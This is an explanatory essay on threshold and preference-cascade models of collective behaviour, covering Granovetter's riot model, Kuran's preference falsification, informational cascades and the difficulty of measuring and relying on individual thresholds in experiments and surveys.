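# Testing threshold and preference-cascade models: the evidence, the objections and their use in AI forecasting

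## The models and what they claim

Threshold models explain collective behaviour by assuming that many people will do a thing only once enough others are doing it. Social scientists have applied them to riots, strikes, elections, the spread of contraception and the racial segregation of neighbourhoods. Preference-cascade models, a later type, add that people hide what they want while speaking up is risky, so a government or a settled opinion can look much more secure than it is. Both describe how a public that seemed calm can change very quickly, which makes them tempting tools for forecasting a sudden shift in concern about artificial intelligence (AI).

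The idea predates its name. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* cites Herbert Simon's 1954 analysis of voters who lean towards the expected winner or the underdog as an early version. In the early 1970s, Thomas Schelling modelled how neighbourhoods "tip" from one racial composition to another as households leave.

### Granovetter's riot

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) generalized Schelling's idea. He considered choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, where the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others choose each option. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. The chance of arrest falls as a riot grows, so someone with a lot to lose waits for more people to join. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls instigators, will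 act even if no one else has. He assigns a threshold of 100% to people who will never join.

A person's threshold sums up everything that affects the choice, including factors unrelated to other people. A grudge against the police lowers it, a job the person would lose if arrested raises it, and two people can have the same threshold for different reasons.

The model's one restriction is that a person who joins as participation rises must not drop out as it rises further. In economists' terms, the choice must be one of strategic complements, where expecting more others to act makes a person more likely to act. With strategic substitutes, such as volunteering for a chore, the same expectation makes a person less likely to act. Granovetter's own example of an exception is a diner in a strange town, who avoids an empty restaurant but also avoids one so full that the wait would be unbearable.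 A cautious rioter might likewise join at 50% participation and go home at 90%, for fear that so large a riot would bring reprisals. If a crowd includes people like that, its size may never settle.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. A chain in which each person's action meets the threshold of the next is called a cascade.

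If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator breaks a window and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The riot shrinks from 100 people to one, although the two crowds share 99 members. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them. Both reporters would have misjudged the people in the square, because they would have inferred individual dispositions from a collective outcome.

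### Where the process stops

The general rule is short. The threshold distribution records how many people in a population have each threshold. Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at most r. If a share r(t) of the crowd has joined by step t, then the share that has joined one step later consists of exactly those people whose thresholds are at or below r(t):

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

So if 60% are in, the next step brings participation to whatever share of the crowd has a threshold of 60% or less. Growth stops when a step adds nobody, which is to say at the first r for which

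r = F(r)

The process can be shown on a graph with participation r on the horizontal axis, F(r) on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. Starting from the left, each round of recruitment is a step up to the curve and then across to the diagonal. The crowd grows while the curve is above the diagonal and stops at the first point where the curve crosses it from above. Further right, the curve may cross the diagonal again from below, at a tipping point beyond which growth sustains itself. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the curve stays one person above the diagonal until everyone has joined. Swapping the single threshold makes the curve touch the diagonal at one rioter, so the process stops there.

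Granovetter's second example is less artificial than the first, in which 100 people had 100 consecutive thresholds. He gave the crowd thresholds that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 25, and varied only the standard deviation (how widely the thresholds spread around the mean). As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the number of rioters grows gradually to about six. Just past that point it jumps to nearly 100, then declines towards 50 as the standard deviation increases further.

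The average threshold stays the same, and only the spread around it changes. With a standard deviation of 10, r = F(r) holds at about one rioter, about 14 and nearly 100. A crowd that starts with no rioters stops at about one, although if 15 people joined at once, the rest would follow. As the standard deviation rises, more people have very low thresholds, and the two lower solutions move towards each other until they merge and disappear at about 12.2. The riot then grows until nearly everyone has joined. Granovetter admits that this explanation is purely mathematical and has no obvious sociological counterpart. In a real crowd, the change in spread might come from a few people arriving or leaving, which is too small a change for anyone to think of as the cause.

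### Chance, and whether one instigator is enough

Real crowds are rarely a perfect cross-section of a population, so Granovetter imagined a city whose residents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and treated each crowd of 100 as a random sample of them. About 37% of such crowds contain no instigator, meaning someone with a threshold of 0%. Another 14% contain exactly one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%. Just over half of all crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, even though everyone in a perfectly representative crowd would riot. Two cities with identical populations could have very different histories of rioting purely by chance.

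Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, worked out the full range of chances. The calculation starts with one guaranteed instigator and N − 1 other people with random thresholds. For the cascade to stop at exactly k people, k − 1 others must join in an unbroken sequence, and every one of the remaining N − k must have a threshold above k. Hence the probability of stopping at k is

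P(k) = C(N − 1, k − 1) × Q(k) × [1 − F(k/N)]^(N − k)

Here C(N − 1, k − 1) counts the ways of choosing the joiners, and Q(k) is the probability that a cascade within a given group of k reaches all k members. Fontanari finds Q(k) from the fact that a cascade within such a group must stop at some size, so the probabilities of stopping at each smaller size and of reaching k add up to 1. This gives Q(2) from Q(1), Q(3) from Q(1) and Q(2), and so on.

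The formula is much simpler when thresholds are drawn at random from an even spread. In a crowd of 100, the instigator then stays alone about 37% of the time, and the average riot has about 12 people. The whole crowd joins, as in Granovetter's famous example, in only one case out of 100.

Fontanari then varied the shape of the distribution with two parameters and found that threshold models don't always produce sudden jumps. A small α means many people have very low thresholds, and a small β means many have very high ones. In a large population, a lone instigator moves only a negligible share of people when α is 1 or more, because too few will follow the first one or two. When α is below 1, large cascades become possible, and β determines whether participation jumps or rises smoothly. If β is exactly 1, participation jumps from nobody to everybody as α falls past 1. If β is smaller, a group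 with very high thresholds holds out, and participation rises smoothly as α falls. With β at 0.5 and α at 0.9, Fontanari's approximation puts the final share at roughly one person in a thousand. When both parameters are above 1, a complete cascade can still happen, but only if a sizeable share of the population starts it together.

### Kuran's hidden preferences

Thresholds describe what people will do, which may differ from what they want to do. Granovetter gives the example of interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to break the law and did not much want to. None could admit this to the group without losing status, so each went along with the rest.

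The economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built that gap into a model. He wanted to explain why revolutions such as Iran's in 1978–79 surprise almost everyone, even their leaders, yet seem inevitable afterwards. In his terms, a private preference is what a person wants and would support in a secret ballot, while a public preference is what they say or show they want. Preference falsification means expressing a public preference that differs from one's private one because of perceived social pressure.

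Two costs pull against each other. Speaking out costs a person the rewards that supporters of the government enjoy and may bring punishment, and this cost shrinks as the opposition grows. Hiding costs the person some integrity, and that cost is greater the more they dislike the government. Suppose that x, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly someone privately favours the opposition, and that s is the share of society they expect to side with it. Kuran's comparison then comes to this:

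- backing the government is worth g(1 − s) + N(1 − x)
- backing the opposition is worth h(s) + N(x)

The functions g and h are the reputational rewards in each camp, which rise with the size of the camp, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. As s rises, backing the government loses value and backing the opposition gains it. A person's threshold is the s at which the two options have equal value. Kuran leaves out any hope of changing who governs because, he reasons, each person's effect on the outcome is so small that people ignore it.

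Kuran's citizens react to the opposition they expect, whereas Granovetter's rioters react to people who have already joined. In Kuran's model, a speech or a rumour can therefore start a cascade before anyone has acted.

Kuran's diagrams show several societies in which nobody publicly opposes the government, so an observer counting protesters could not tell them apart. They differ in how opposition would respond if people came to expect more of it. In one, no rise in expected opposition, however large, could start a revolution. In another, expected opposition would have to exceed 50%, and actual opposition would then grow to 80%. In a third, an expectation of just over 20% would be enough for opposition to reach 100%.

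In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) applied the theory to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. He argued that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of these governments so well that they misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. He also predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. The article illustrates the theory with a simpler example, a society of ten people. Each person has a threshold, which is the percentage of society that must already be in opposition before that person will join.

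| Case | Thresholds of persons 1 to 10 (%) | Opposition settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| Person 2 falls from 20 to 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| The same fall, but person 3 has 30 | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

At the start, only person 1 opposes the government openly. Then person 2 has an unpleasant encounter at a ministry, and her threshold drops to 10%. She joins, which raises the opposition to 20%, enough for person 3 to join, and so on until only person 10 still supports the government. If person 3's threshold had been 30% instead of 20%, the same encounter would have added only one dissident.

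The two articles seem to conflict on whether growing private discontent can start a revolution by itself. In 1989 Kuran held that it can help make a revolution possible but cannot start one, because in his diagrams even the government's bitterest enemies keep quiet while they expect to be alone. In the ten-person society, one woman's private anger is enough, because person 1 speaks out regardless of what others do. Whether discontent alone can set off a cascade therefore seems to depend on whether anyone is already willing to speak out alone.

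### Neighbouring ideas

An informational cascade can look just like a threshold cascade to an observer. The classic models are those of Banerjee (1992) and of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), which *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* treats as related work that departs from the critical-mass pattern. Suppose two restaurants stand side by side and each passer-by has a private hint, correct two times in three, about which is better. If the first two people both pick the one on the left, the third has reason to follow them even when her own hint favours the one on the right, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth person then learns nothing new from her choice, and everyone may end up in the worse restaurant.

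The diners in that story copy each other because they treat others' choices as evidence about the food, not because they mind eating alone, so one trustworthy review could stop the copying. A would-be rioter, however, may know every relevant fact and still wait, because rioting is safe only when others join in.

Actual movements probably mix the two. Watts and Dodds (2009), in *Threshold Models of Social Influence*, list both the desire to affiliate with a cause and inferences about its likely success among the reasons people join collective action. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to change the public's beliefs about the level of antigovernment feeling. In this model, people learn from others' acts, as in an informational cascade, but they learn how many others are discontented, which is what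 a person with a threshold wants to know.

Widespread preference falsification tends to produce pluralistic ignorance, in which most people misjudge what most others privately think. Hidden behaviour can cause a similar problem. Granovetter gives the example of villagers who adopt family planning but keep it to themselves. Enough of them may have adopted it to meet many of their neighbours' thresholds, but the neighbours do not act because they do not know.

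Correcting the mistake may not be enough. If ten employees each receive a private letter revealing that eight of them oppose their manager's plan, each learns the truth but not whether the others got a letter. Anyone who will object only if others do may keep waiting. If someone reads the letter aloud at a meeting, the figure becomes common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters most when people must decide at the same moment. In Granovetter's riot, people join one after another, so each needs only to see how many have already joined.

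### Four claims that need different evidence

People who say public opinion is ripe for a cascade are usually making several claims at once, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

One claim is that people respond to others' participation. But when many people act at around the same time, they may all be responding to the same event. Granovetter borrows Max Weber's example of people along a street putting up umbrellas when a shower starts, which they could do without copying anyone. A record of many people acting in quick succession is therefore not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Researchers have to vary how many others act, or seem to act, while keeping the rest of the situation the same. They might also find that a large turnout makes people less likely to join, if people decide that the cause can manage without them.

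An average response to others' participation does not establish the further claim that people differ in how much participation they need before joining. Suppose raising visible turnout from 10% to 20% brings out five more people in every 100. Those five may have had thresholds in that range while the other 95 were unmoved, or all 100 may have become slightly more likely to come. The two crowds could behave quite differently at 30%. Telling them apart requires information about individuals, which is hard to get before they act. One source is the strategy method, an experimental procedure in which people state what they would do at every possible level of participation by others.

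Another separate claim is that some people hide their views. A lecture hall can empty in a cascade even when everyone's boredom was obvious, and people can hide their opinions for decades without a cascade following. Testing this claim requires comparing what people express in public with what they express when their answers are concealed. A list experiment, for example, is a survey that estimates how common a sensitive view is without any respondent revealing their own.

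The last claim is that small causes can therefore have large effects. Granovetter's two crowds prove this mathematically. Whether it holds for a particular population is an empirical question about the exact shape of the threshold distribution, especially just above the current level of participation, and Fontanari's smooth case shows why the answer should not be assumed. A sudden change in behaviour does not settle the question either, because a large shock that lowered everyone's threshold to zero on the same day would produce an equally steep rise in participation without a cascade.

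## Whether thresholds can be observed

Anyone who knows the threshold distribution F can use Granovetter's rule, r = F(r), to calculate how large a crowd will grow. Measuring F is harder, because a person's threshold is defined by what they would do at levels of participation that may never occur.

Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2026) point out in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* that researchers see each person in a real diffusion process at only one level of participation, which is not enough to identify the person's threshold. If a nurse joins a strike when 30% of her colleagues are already out, her threshold is at most 30%, but it could be 10% or zero. A colleague who works through the whole strike, which peaks at 45%, has a threshold above 45%, but he might have walked out at 46% or not at all.

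The same limit applies to the strike as a whole. If it settles at 45%, then 45% of the staff have thresholds at or below 45%, which gives one point on the curve F. If the staff had walked out in separate rounds, each responding to the last, the size of each round would give another point lower on the curve. But no record of the strike shows the curve above 45%, which a forecaster needs to predict what would happen if a few more people walked out.

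### Counting friends at the moment of joining

Researchers have often assumed that a person's threshold equals the number of friends who had already acted when that person did. Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion*, found this practice in sociology, economics, medicine and information science. The practice assigns each person the highest threshold consistent with the record, so its errors are all overestimates.

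Counting how many friends have already joined when a person joins can overstate that person's threshold, even in a group of three. For example, Ruth, Omar and Jill are all friends with one another. Ruth will post a slogan online whatever anyone else does, while Omar and Jill will each post it once one friend has. Ruth posts, then Omar sees her post and adds his own. By the time Jill looks at her phone and posts too, both friends have posted, so the count gives her a threshold of two, or 100% of her friends, although one would have been enough. If Jill had looked before Omar, the count would have overstated his threshold instead. An analyst who relied on the count would also wrongly predict that Jill would have stayed silent without Omar.

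Knowing when people looked and held back helps to identify their thresholds. Suppose Jill checked her phone when no friend had posted, and did nothing. She checked again when exactly one friend had posted, and she posted too. Her threshold must be one. If two friends had posted by her second check, her threshold could be one or two.

Thresholds can rarely be measured precisely when people have many friends. Berry and colleagues simulated cascades among 1,000 people. When people had 12 connections on average, about 721 joined, and the researchers could determine the precise thresholds of about 113 of them. With 20 connections, about 983 joined, but the number with a precise threshold fell to 13. In another simulation, everyone except the initial adopters needed 20% of their friends to have acted. But when thresholds were estimated from the share of friends who had acted by the time each person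 joined, the estimates were spread almost evenly across the range, and about a tenth of people appeared to need all of their friends to act first. An analyst using this method would have wrongly concluded that thresholds varied widely.

The problem also affects unusually detailed real data. The same researchers followed 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users, assuming that users were up to date with their contacts' posts whenever they posted. About 21% of first uses had an uncertain threshold, excluding those by people who used a hashtag before any of their contacts. The researchers then estimated how the chance of adopting a hashtag changed with the number of contacts already using it, once with the highest possible thresholds and once with the lowest. For 19 of the 50 hashtags, the highest thresholds implied that people were more likely to adopt after a second contact had done so than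 after the first, while the lowest implied that they were less likely to.

Berry and colleagues propose a partial remedy. An analyst can work out how thresholds vary with characteristics such as age or wealth among people whose thresholds are clear, then use that pattern to estimate everyone else's. In their simulations, this reduced the typical error from 3.1 to 8.1 times the unavoidable minimum to less than 1.4 times. But they made the simulated thresholds depend on a characteristic that the analyst could see. In real populations, nobody knows in advance which characteristics matter, and the people with clear thresholds may be unusual in other ways, such as having few friends.

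In March 2013, 3 million Facebook users changed their profile picture to an equals sign in support of same-sex marriage. State and Adamic report in *The Diffusion of Support in an Online Social Movement* that most of them had seen several friends do so first. That fits a threshold model, but the number of friends a user had seen is only an upper limit on the number that user needed. They also found that demographic characteristics and a general tendency to change profile pictures played a part.

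### Friends who would have acted anyway

Even an upper limit is meaningful only if friends' actions had some effect. People tend to befriend others like themselves (homophily), and friends often live in the same place and follow the same news. Two friends who both changed their picture might have held the same view for years and read the same appeal that morning. In that case neither was waiting for the other, and their thresholds can't be inferred from the order in which they acted. The clean cases in the Twitter data have the same problem. A user who didn't adopt a hashtag after one contact used it, but did after a second contact used it, might have been reacting to news that broke in between.

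*Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (Jackson and Storms, 2017) shows how to estimate a threshold from a snapshot of behaviour in a network. The method assumes that peer influence is real and, in its basic form, that everyone has the same threshold. Suppose each student in a school smokes if at least a share q of their friends do, and nobody wants to switch. If 50% of one smoker's friends smoke, q is at most 50%. If 40% of a non-smoker's friends smoke, q is above 40%. Each student gives only one limit, but because q is the same for everyone, the two limits together place it between 40% and 50%. In real data some limits will contradict each other, so the best estimate is the q that wrongly predicts the behaviour of the fewest students.

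Jackson and Storms applied this approach to smoking in a US high school. A threshold expressed as a share of friends explained the students' behaviour better than one expressed as a number.

However, homophily alone could produce a similar pattern. If students chose friends with the same habits and nobody influenced anyone, smokers would still have many smoking friends and non-smokers few, and the method would still return a best-fitting q. That q is a threshold only if the students influenced each other, which a snapshot cannot establish. Assuming that everyone has the same threshold also removes the differences between people that drive Granovetter's model. An appendix adds results for people with different thresholds, but without further information or assumptions, a single snapshot gives only one limit on each person's threshold.

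Experimenters can rule out homophily by randomly choosing how many of a person's friends to show as having acted. Berry and colleagues note that this design also avoids the overestimation. It measures how likely people are, on average, to act at each level of participation. But each person sees only one level, so the averages don't show individual thresholds.

### Thresholds that depend on who knows whom

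Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019) take the objection further in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*. They argue that nobody can observe the threshold distribution in Granovetter's model, because it emerges from people's individual traits and their positions in a social network. Traits such as education and social class make people more or less inclined to act, and network position affects whose example reaches them. Wiedermann and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to work out a person's threshold without knowing or assuming something about both. They also see little basis for assuming that the distribution has any particular shape, such as Granovetter's bell curve.

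Suppose two people in a town will each join a boycott once half of their friends have. One is friends with the organizers and joins when 2% of the town is taking part. The other has cautious friends and joins when participation reaches 60%. Their thresholds differ when measured against the whole town, although they follow the same rule. If they swapped friends, they would swap thresholds too, without either changing their mind about the boycott.

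Wiedermann and colleagues simulated a network in which every undecided person joins once more than a certain share of their neighbours has joined. Although that share was the same for everyone, the thresholds varied widely when measured against the whole population. A broad distribution of measured thresholds therefore does not prove that some people are bolder than others.

Their solution is to reduce how much depends on the distribution. They divide a population into A people who will certainly act, C who might, and others who never will. The number acting, R, then follows the rule

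R(t + 1) = A + C × F(R(t))

Here F(R) is the share of the undecided group whose thresholds are at or below R. If 10 people out of 100 will certainly act and another 50 might, participation must settle between 10 and 60, whatever F is. Wiedermann and colleagues believe that analysts can easily observe the size of both groups, because the number certain to act reflects what people do and the number who might act reflects how widely people accept the action.

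An analyst still needs F to predict where in that range participation will settle. Wiedermann and colleagues derive F from the network and the share of neighbours who must act before a person joins them, so the analyst has to know that share instead. In a simulation where 56% of people were at least potentially willing to act, and each needed 20% of their neighbours to act first, a cascade could reach nearly all of the willing once about 5% of the population was certain to act. When the required share was 50%, no large cascade occurred, however many of the willing were certain to act. Estimates of how many people are willing may also be wrong if some of them hide their views.

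The argument is convincing when an outsider infers thresholds from participation across a whole population. It is weaker when a researcher asks people how many members of a specific group would have to act before they would act themselves. Their answers don't depend on their position in a network, although the researcher would still need to know who sees whom to predict a cascade.

### Asking for a decision at every level

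With the strategy method, which dates from the 1960s, researchers don't have to wait for participation to reach a given level. Lazzaro and colleagues used it in an experiment in which people decided whether to adopt risky products, represented by lotteries. It worked as follows:

1. Participants learned that they would later belong to a group with four other people.
2. Without knowing what those people would do, they chose whether to adopt if none of the four did, if one did, and so on up to four.
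3. The researchers worked out how many of the four adopted.
4. They paid each participant according to the choice that the participant had made for that number.

Someone who answers "no" for zero and one, and "yes" for two, three and four, has a threshold of two out of four.

Participants had a financial reason to answer honestly. They could not affect how many others adopted, and they did not know which of their five answers would count, so a false answer could lose them money but could not gain them any. Because each participant's choice depended on the others' choices, the researchers settled the payments by placing participants in a simulated network with four neighbours each and applying their answers in rounds until nobody else adopted.

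Homophily cannot explain the results, because the same person answers all five questions with the same tastes and information. The method can also reveal people who have no threshold and so do not fit Granovetter's model, such as someone who would adopt if one other person did but not if all four did. Lazzaro and colleagues found that 92.9% of the sets of answers fit a threshold. They acknowledge that the method may encourage such consistent answers, and they presented the cases in increasing order, which probably made a consistent pattern easier to follow.

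The thresholds are also coarse. A person who says "no" for zero out of four and "yes" for one out of four might need anything up to 25% participation in a large crowd. Answers like these could not distinguish Granovetter's two crowds, which differed only in one person's threshold.

### A survey on affirmative action

Janas, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2024) used a related method in *Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior*, a working paper that has since been revised. They asked more than 5,000 Asian, Black, Hispanic and White adults in the US about their support for affirmative action, a divisive political issue.

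Their preregistered plan, *Eliciting thresholds for collective behavior* (2023), describes the incentives. The researchers would donate on each participant's behalf to a default organization, which would favour affirmative action for half of the participants and oppose it for the other half. Participants could make their choice of recipient depend on what other participants did. For 80% of them, choosing for themselves instead of accepting the default would put their email address on a public website. The other 20% would stay anonymous.

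Each participant would state two thresholds, one for a representative sample of US residents and one for a group more like the participant. Depending on the version of the survey, that group would share the participant's gender, race, or a combination of characteristics that also included age, education and place of residence. This partly answers Wiedermann and colleagues, because each threshold refers to a specific group.

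In the original version of their paper, Janas and colleagues reported that most men and women in all four racial groups made their support for affirmative action depend on how many others supported it. As the researchers had predicted, both the benefits people expected from the policy and the pressure they felt to conform influenced their thresholds. The revised version also reports large differences between individuals.

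The federal government's support for affirmative action then changed, and so did people's thresholds, although their beliefs and the benefits they perceived stayed the same. If stated thresholds only expressed opinions about the policy, they should have stayed the same too. Janas and colleagues conclude that thresholds contain information that standard measures miss. But the questions about benefits and beliefs may have been too blunt to detect a real change. Either way, a threshold measured before a policy change may be a poor guide afterwards.

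The survey does not show whether people follow a threshold rule. Lazzaro and colleagues note that asking people for the point at which they would switch, as Janas and colleagues did, assumes that they follow such a rule. A person who would back a cause with moderate support but lose interest once it became popular could not answer accurately.

### Working thresholds out from choices

Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024), in *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, study people's choices instead of asking about their thresholds. In their experiments, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, participants could choose between hypothetical options that differed in their features and in how many others had chosen them, or reject all the options. They then used a statistical model to estimate from each participant's choices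 how much that person valued each feature and the status quo, and how much weight the person gave to other people's choices.

The threshold follows from those three values:

threshold = (value of the status quo − value of the option's features) ÷ weight on others' choices

Suppose someone values doing without a messaging app at 10 and the app's features at 7. She will install it only if its popularity among her friends adds at least 3. If that added value is proportional to the share of her friends who use the app, and reaches 10 when all of them do, her threshold is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. If she valued the features at more than 10, she would install the app even if none of her friends used it. If she valued them at less than zero, she would not install it even if all of them did.

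In one experiment, 296 people chose between carbon-capture policies that differed in cost, starting date and required distance from homes, among other things. They also saw the percentage of peers who supported each policy. In the other, 300 people chose between messaging apps that differed in their features and in the percentage of friends already using them.

To test the estimates, Tanase and colleagues left out each of a person's choices in turn, estimated the thresholds from the rest, and used them to predict the missing choice. They predicted that the person would pick the option whose popularity most exceeded their threshold for it. In both experiments, the predictions were significantly more accurate than predictions from thresholds drawn at random.

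Random thresholds are a weak baseline, however. The estimated thresholds include information about which features a person likes, which would improve the predictions even if nobody cared what others chose. A stricter test would compare them with a model that uses data on a person's tastes but not on other people's choices.

The results suggest that this matters, especially for the carbon-capture policies. A change in a policy's popularity could have altered a person's decision to support it in only 20% of the person-policy pairs. For the messaging apps, the figure was 61%. The difference makes sense because an app is more useful when friends have it, while a policy costs the same however many people like it.

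The 20% figure seems hard to reconcile with the finding that most people's support for affirmative action depends on others. The policies are different, and Janas and colleagues used real donations that were often public, while the choices about carbon capture were hypothetical. Asking people to name a threshold may also suggest to them that they should have one. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the method without a study that applies both methods to the same people and the same policy.

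Tanase and colleagues accept that their estimates depend partly on the model. To derive a threshold, the model assumes that popularity always makes an option more attractive, and that each extra percentage point of popularity adds the same amount of appeal. It would therefore misrepresent a person who ignores an option's popularity until a majority has chosen it, or one who avoids whatever is popular.

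### From survey answers to risky acts

These methods show that researchers can measure something like a threshold, at least for some choices. But most uses of threshold models concern choices with much higher stakes. In the lottery experiment, a bad decision cost a participant a few points worth a little money, and in the carbon-capture experiment it cost nothing. The affirmative-action survey comes closest to a public stand, because a respondent's email address might be published. Strikers may lose their jobs, however, and rioters may go to prison. Lazzaro and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to behaviour that is public, morally charged or tied to a person's identity.

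The error could go in either direction. People answering a survey at home may imagine themselves braver than they would be in front of the police, or they may underestimate how strongly a crowd would influence them. Lazzaro and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which people behaved similarly whether they decided in advance for every case (the strategy method) or faced a single case directly. That is reassuring about the method, but making a direct choice in an experiment is still very different from deciding to riot.

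Researchers also lose the financial incentive for honesty, because it depends on their carrying out the decision a participant has stated. They can send a donation, but they can't make someone go on strike because nine colleagues did. In a dictatorship, answering truthfully could also be dangerous, so people who hide their opposition, as in Kuran's model, have good reason to hide how readily they would join a protest.

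Small samples can also miss people at the low end of the distribution, where cascades begin. If 1% of a population would act alone, a random sample of 300 people has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 50, which is enough to estimate how common they are but too few to learn much about where they live or whom they know.

The most direct test would record people's thresholds before a real event and then check whether those people joined when participation reached the levels they had named. Tanase and colleagues simulated how products would spread through real school friendship networks, but they programmed the simulated people to follow the thresholds from the experiments. They left the comparison with actual diffusion to future research.

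## Whether thresholds stay fixed

Granovetter defines a threshold as the point at which the benefits a person sees in acting begin to exceed the costs. A threshold therefore changes whenever the benefits or costs change, or the person's beliefs about them do. A complete list of a town's thresholds made on Monday would help a forecaster on Friday only if the thresholds had stayed the same, and the theory gives no reason to expect that.

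A teacher without tenure might strike only if 60 of her 100 colleagues do, because the school could easily dismiss her. If she gets tenure, 20 might be enough. If she then hears a rumour that the school plans to dismiss every striker, her threshold may rise to 80, even if the rumour is false. For some simple choices, a formula gives the threshold from the payoffs.

Granovetter accepted that a person's threshold changes from one riot to the next, because one riot will seem more dangerous than another or its cause will matter more. He claimed only that thresholds often stay fixed long enough for a crowd's behaviour to settle. That assumption seems safe for a lecture hall that empties in two minutes, but much less so for a campaign that lasts a year.

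Granovetter also warned against inferring a changed threshold from changed behaviour. On his account, members of a lynch mob who seem transformed by the occasion arrive already disposed to join in if enough others do, and only the number of others who have joined changes.

### News, feedback and chance

Events outside the crowd can change people's thresholds. Kuran argues that the French and Iranian revolutions began largely because the authorities eased repression, which made opposition less risky. In Iran, the Shah wanted to pre-empt US President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign, so he gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts. Thresholds for much safer acts can change too. For example, people's thresholds for supporting affirmative action shifted with federal policy.

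The cascade can also change people's thresholds. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9. Five of them march, and the march should stop growing there because the next person needs to see six marching. But the police do nothing, which surprises the five people watching. Each now needs one fewer marcher, so their thresholds fall to 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8, and all of them join. A forecaster who knew every original threshold would have predicted a march of five.

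The watchers' thresholds fell because they learned something unexpected from the march. This differs from ordinary safety in numbers, which a threshold already takes into account. Events can also raise thresholds. In Granovetter's example, the arrival of a large police force at a riot makes taking part riskier for most people but may make it more appealing to those with a particular ideology.

Thresholds can also vary by chance. A man who would usually join two friends at a protest might wait for a third because he slept badly, or go alone because he has just had an argument at work. These variations are unpredictable, but in a large crowd they may partly cancel out. News that reaches the whole crowd can push everyone's thresholds in the same direction, so its effects do not cancel out.

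### Two groups that grow from one to ten

An observer who sees only how many people act may be unable to tell a cascade from a response to news. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, since everyone else is waiting for at least two people. Then one of the people with threshold 2 has a bad day at work, and her threshold falls to 1. She joins, which prompts the other person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all ten are acting.

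In another group, one person has a threshold of 0 and the other nine have a threshold of 5. Again, one person acts alone. Then the group hears shocking news, and every threshold falls to 0. All ten now act, and each would have done so without the others.

In both cases, the observer sees participation rise from one to ten, but only the first group had a cascade. The cause was tiny in the first group and large in the second. An accurate list of the original thresholds would have shown that one small change could bring everyone in the first group to participate, and that no small change could do so in the second, but nobody could have predicted the news from it.

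The order in which people act offers a clue. In the first group they join one at a time, from the lowest threshold to the highest, while in the second each person acts on hearing the news. But a chain of messages can run its course in minutes and news can take days to spread, so timing alone is weak evidence. Three other kinds of evidence would be more informative:

- **What people could see.** A member of the second group who heard the news but knew nothing about the others would still act. In the first group, only the person with threshold 0 would act without seeing anyone else do so.
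- **What people say they would do.** Researchers could use the strategy method just after the trigger, before anyone else had acted. In the second group, all ten would say they would act alone. In the first, nine would still need company.
- **What happens when someone leaves.** Suppose people apply the same threshold to staying as to joining. If the original instigator in the first group goes home, the person with threshold 9 sees only eight others and leaves too. That leaves too few for the person with threshold 8, and the group unravels until nobody is left. In the second group, the other nine stay.

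Real cases may combine the two. If the news had lowered the nine thresholds from 5 to 1 instead of 0, all nine would have joined as soon as they saw the first person act. The rise would have required both the news and that person's example, so it could not be attributed to only one of them.

Granovetter considers his model falsified, in effect, where most thresholds are 0% or 100%, because people's behaviour then does not depend on what others do. By this test, the second group fits the model before the news but not afterwards.

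### How far thresholds moved in an experiment

Lazzaro and colleagues measured how thresholds change when the same people face different choices. Each risky product was an urn of 40 balls. Participants who adopted a product drew a ball at random and won 300 points if it was blue or nothing if it was orange. Those who declined got 100 points for certain. Each of the 399 participants gave a full set of strategy-method answers for each of seven urns, presented in random order.

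The urns varied in attractiveness and uncertainty. In an attractive urn, 90% of the visible balls were blue, compared with 50% in an unattractive one. To vary the uncertainty, the researchers hid the colours of none, a quarter, half or all of the balls. When they hid all of them, attractive and unattractive urns were identical, so there were seven urns instead of eight.

Both features moved thresholds a long way. When participants could see every ball, the average threshold was 0.30 peers out of four for the attractive urn and 1.83 for the unattractive one. These averages exclude people who would not adopt at any level. Hiding half of the balls in the attractive urn had almost as large an effect:

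| Attractive urn | No balls hidden | Half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average threshold, out of four peers | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| Participants with a threshold of 0 or 1 | 82.7% | 35.8% |
| Participants whose choice depended on their peers | 14.0% | 57.6% |

The effect of uncertainty makes sense if people treat others' choices as evidence about the hidden balls. But attractiveness mattered even when participants could see every ball and so had nothing to learn about the odds. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been close to indifferent and let their peers' choices decide. Others may have been unsure how much they valued the gamble, or may have wanted to conform.

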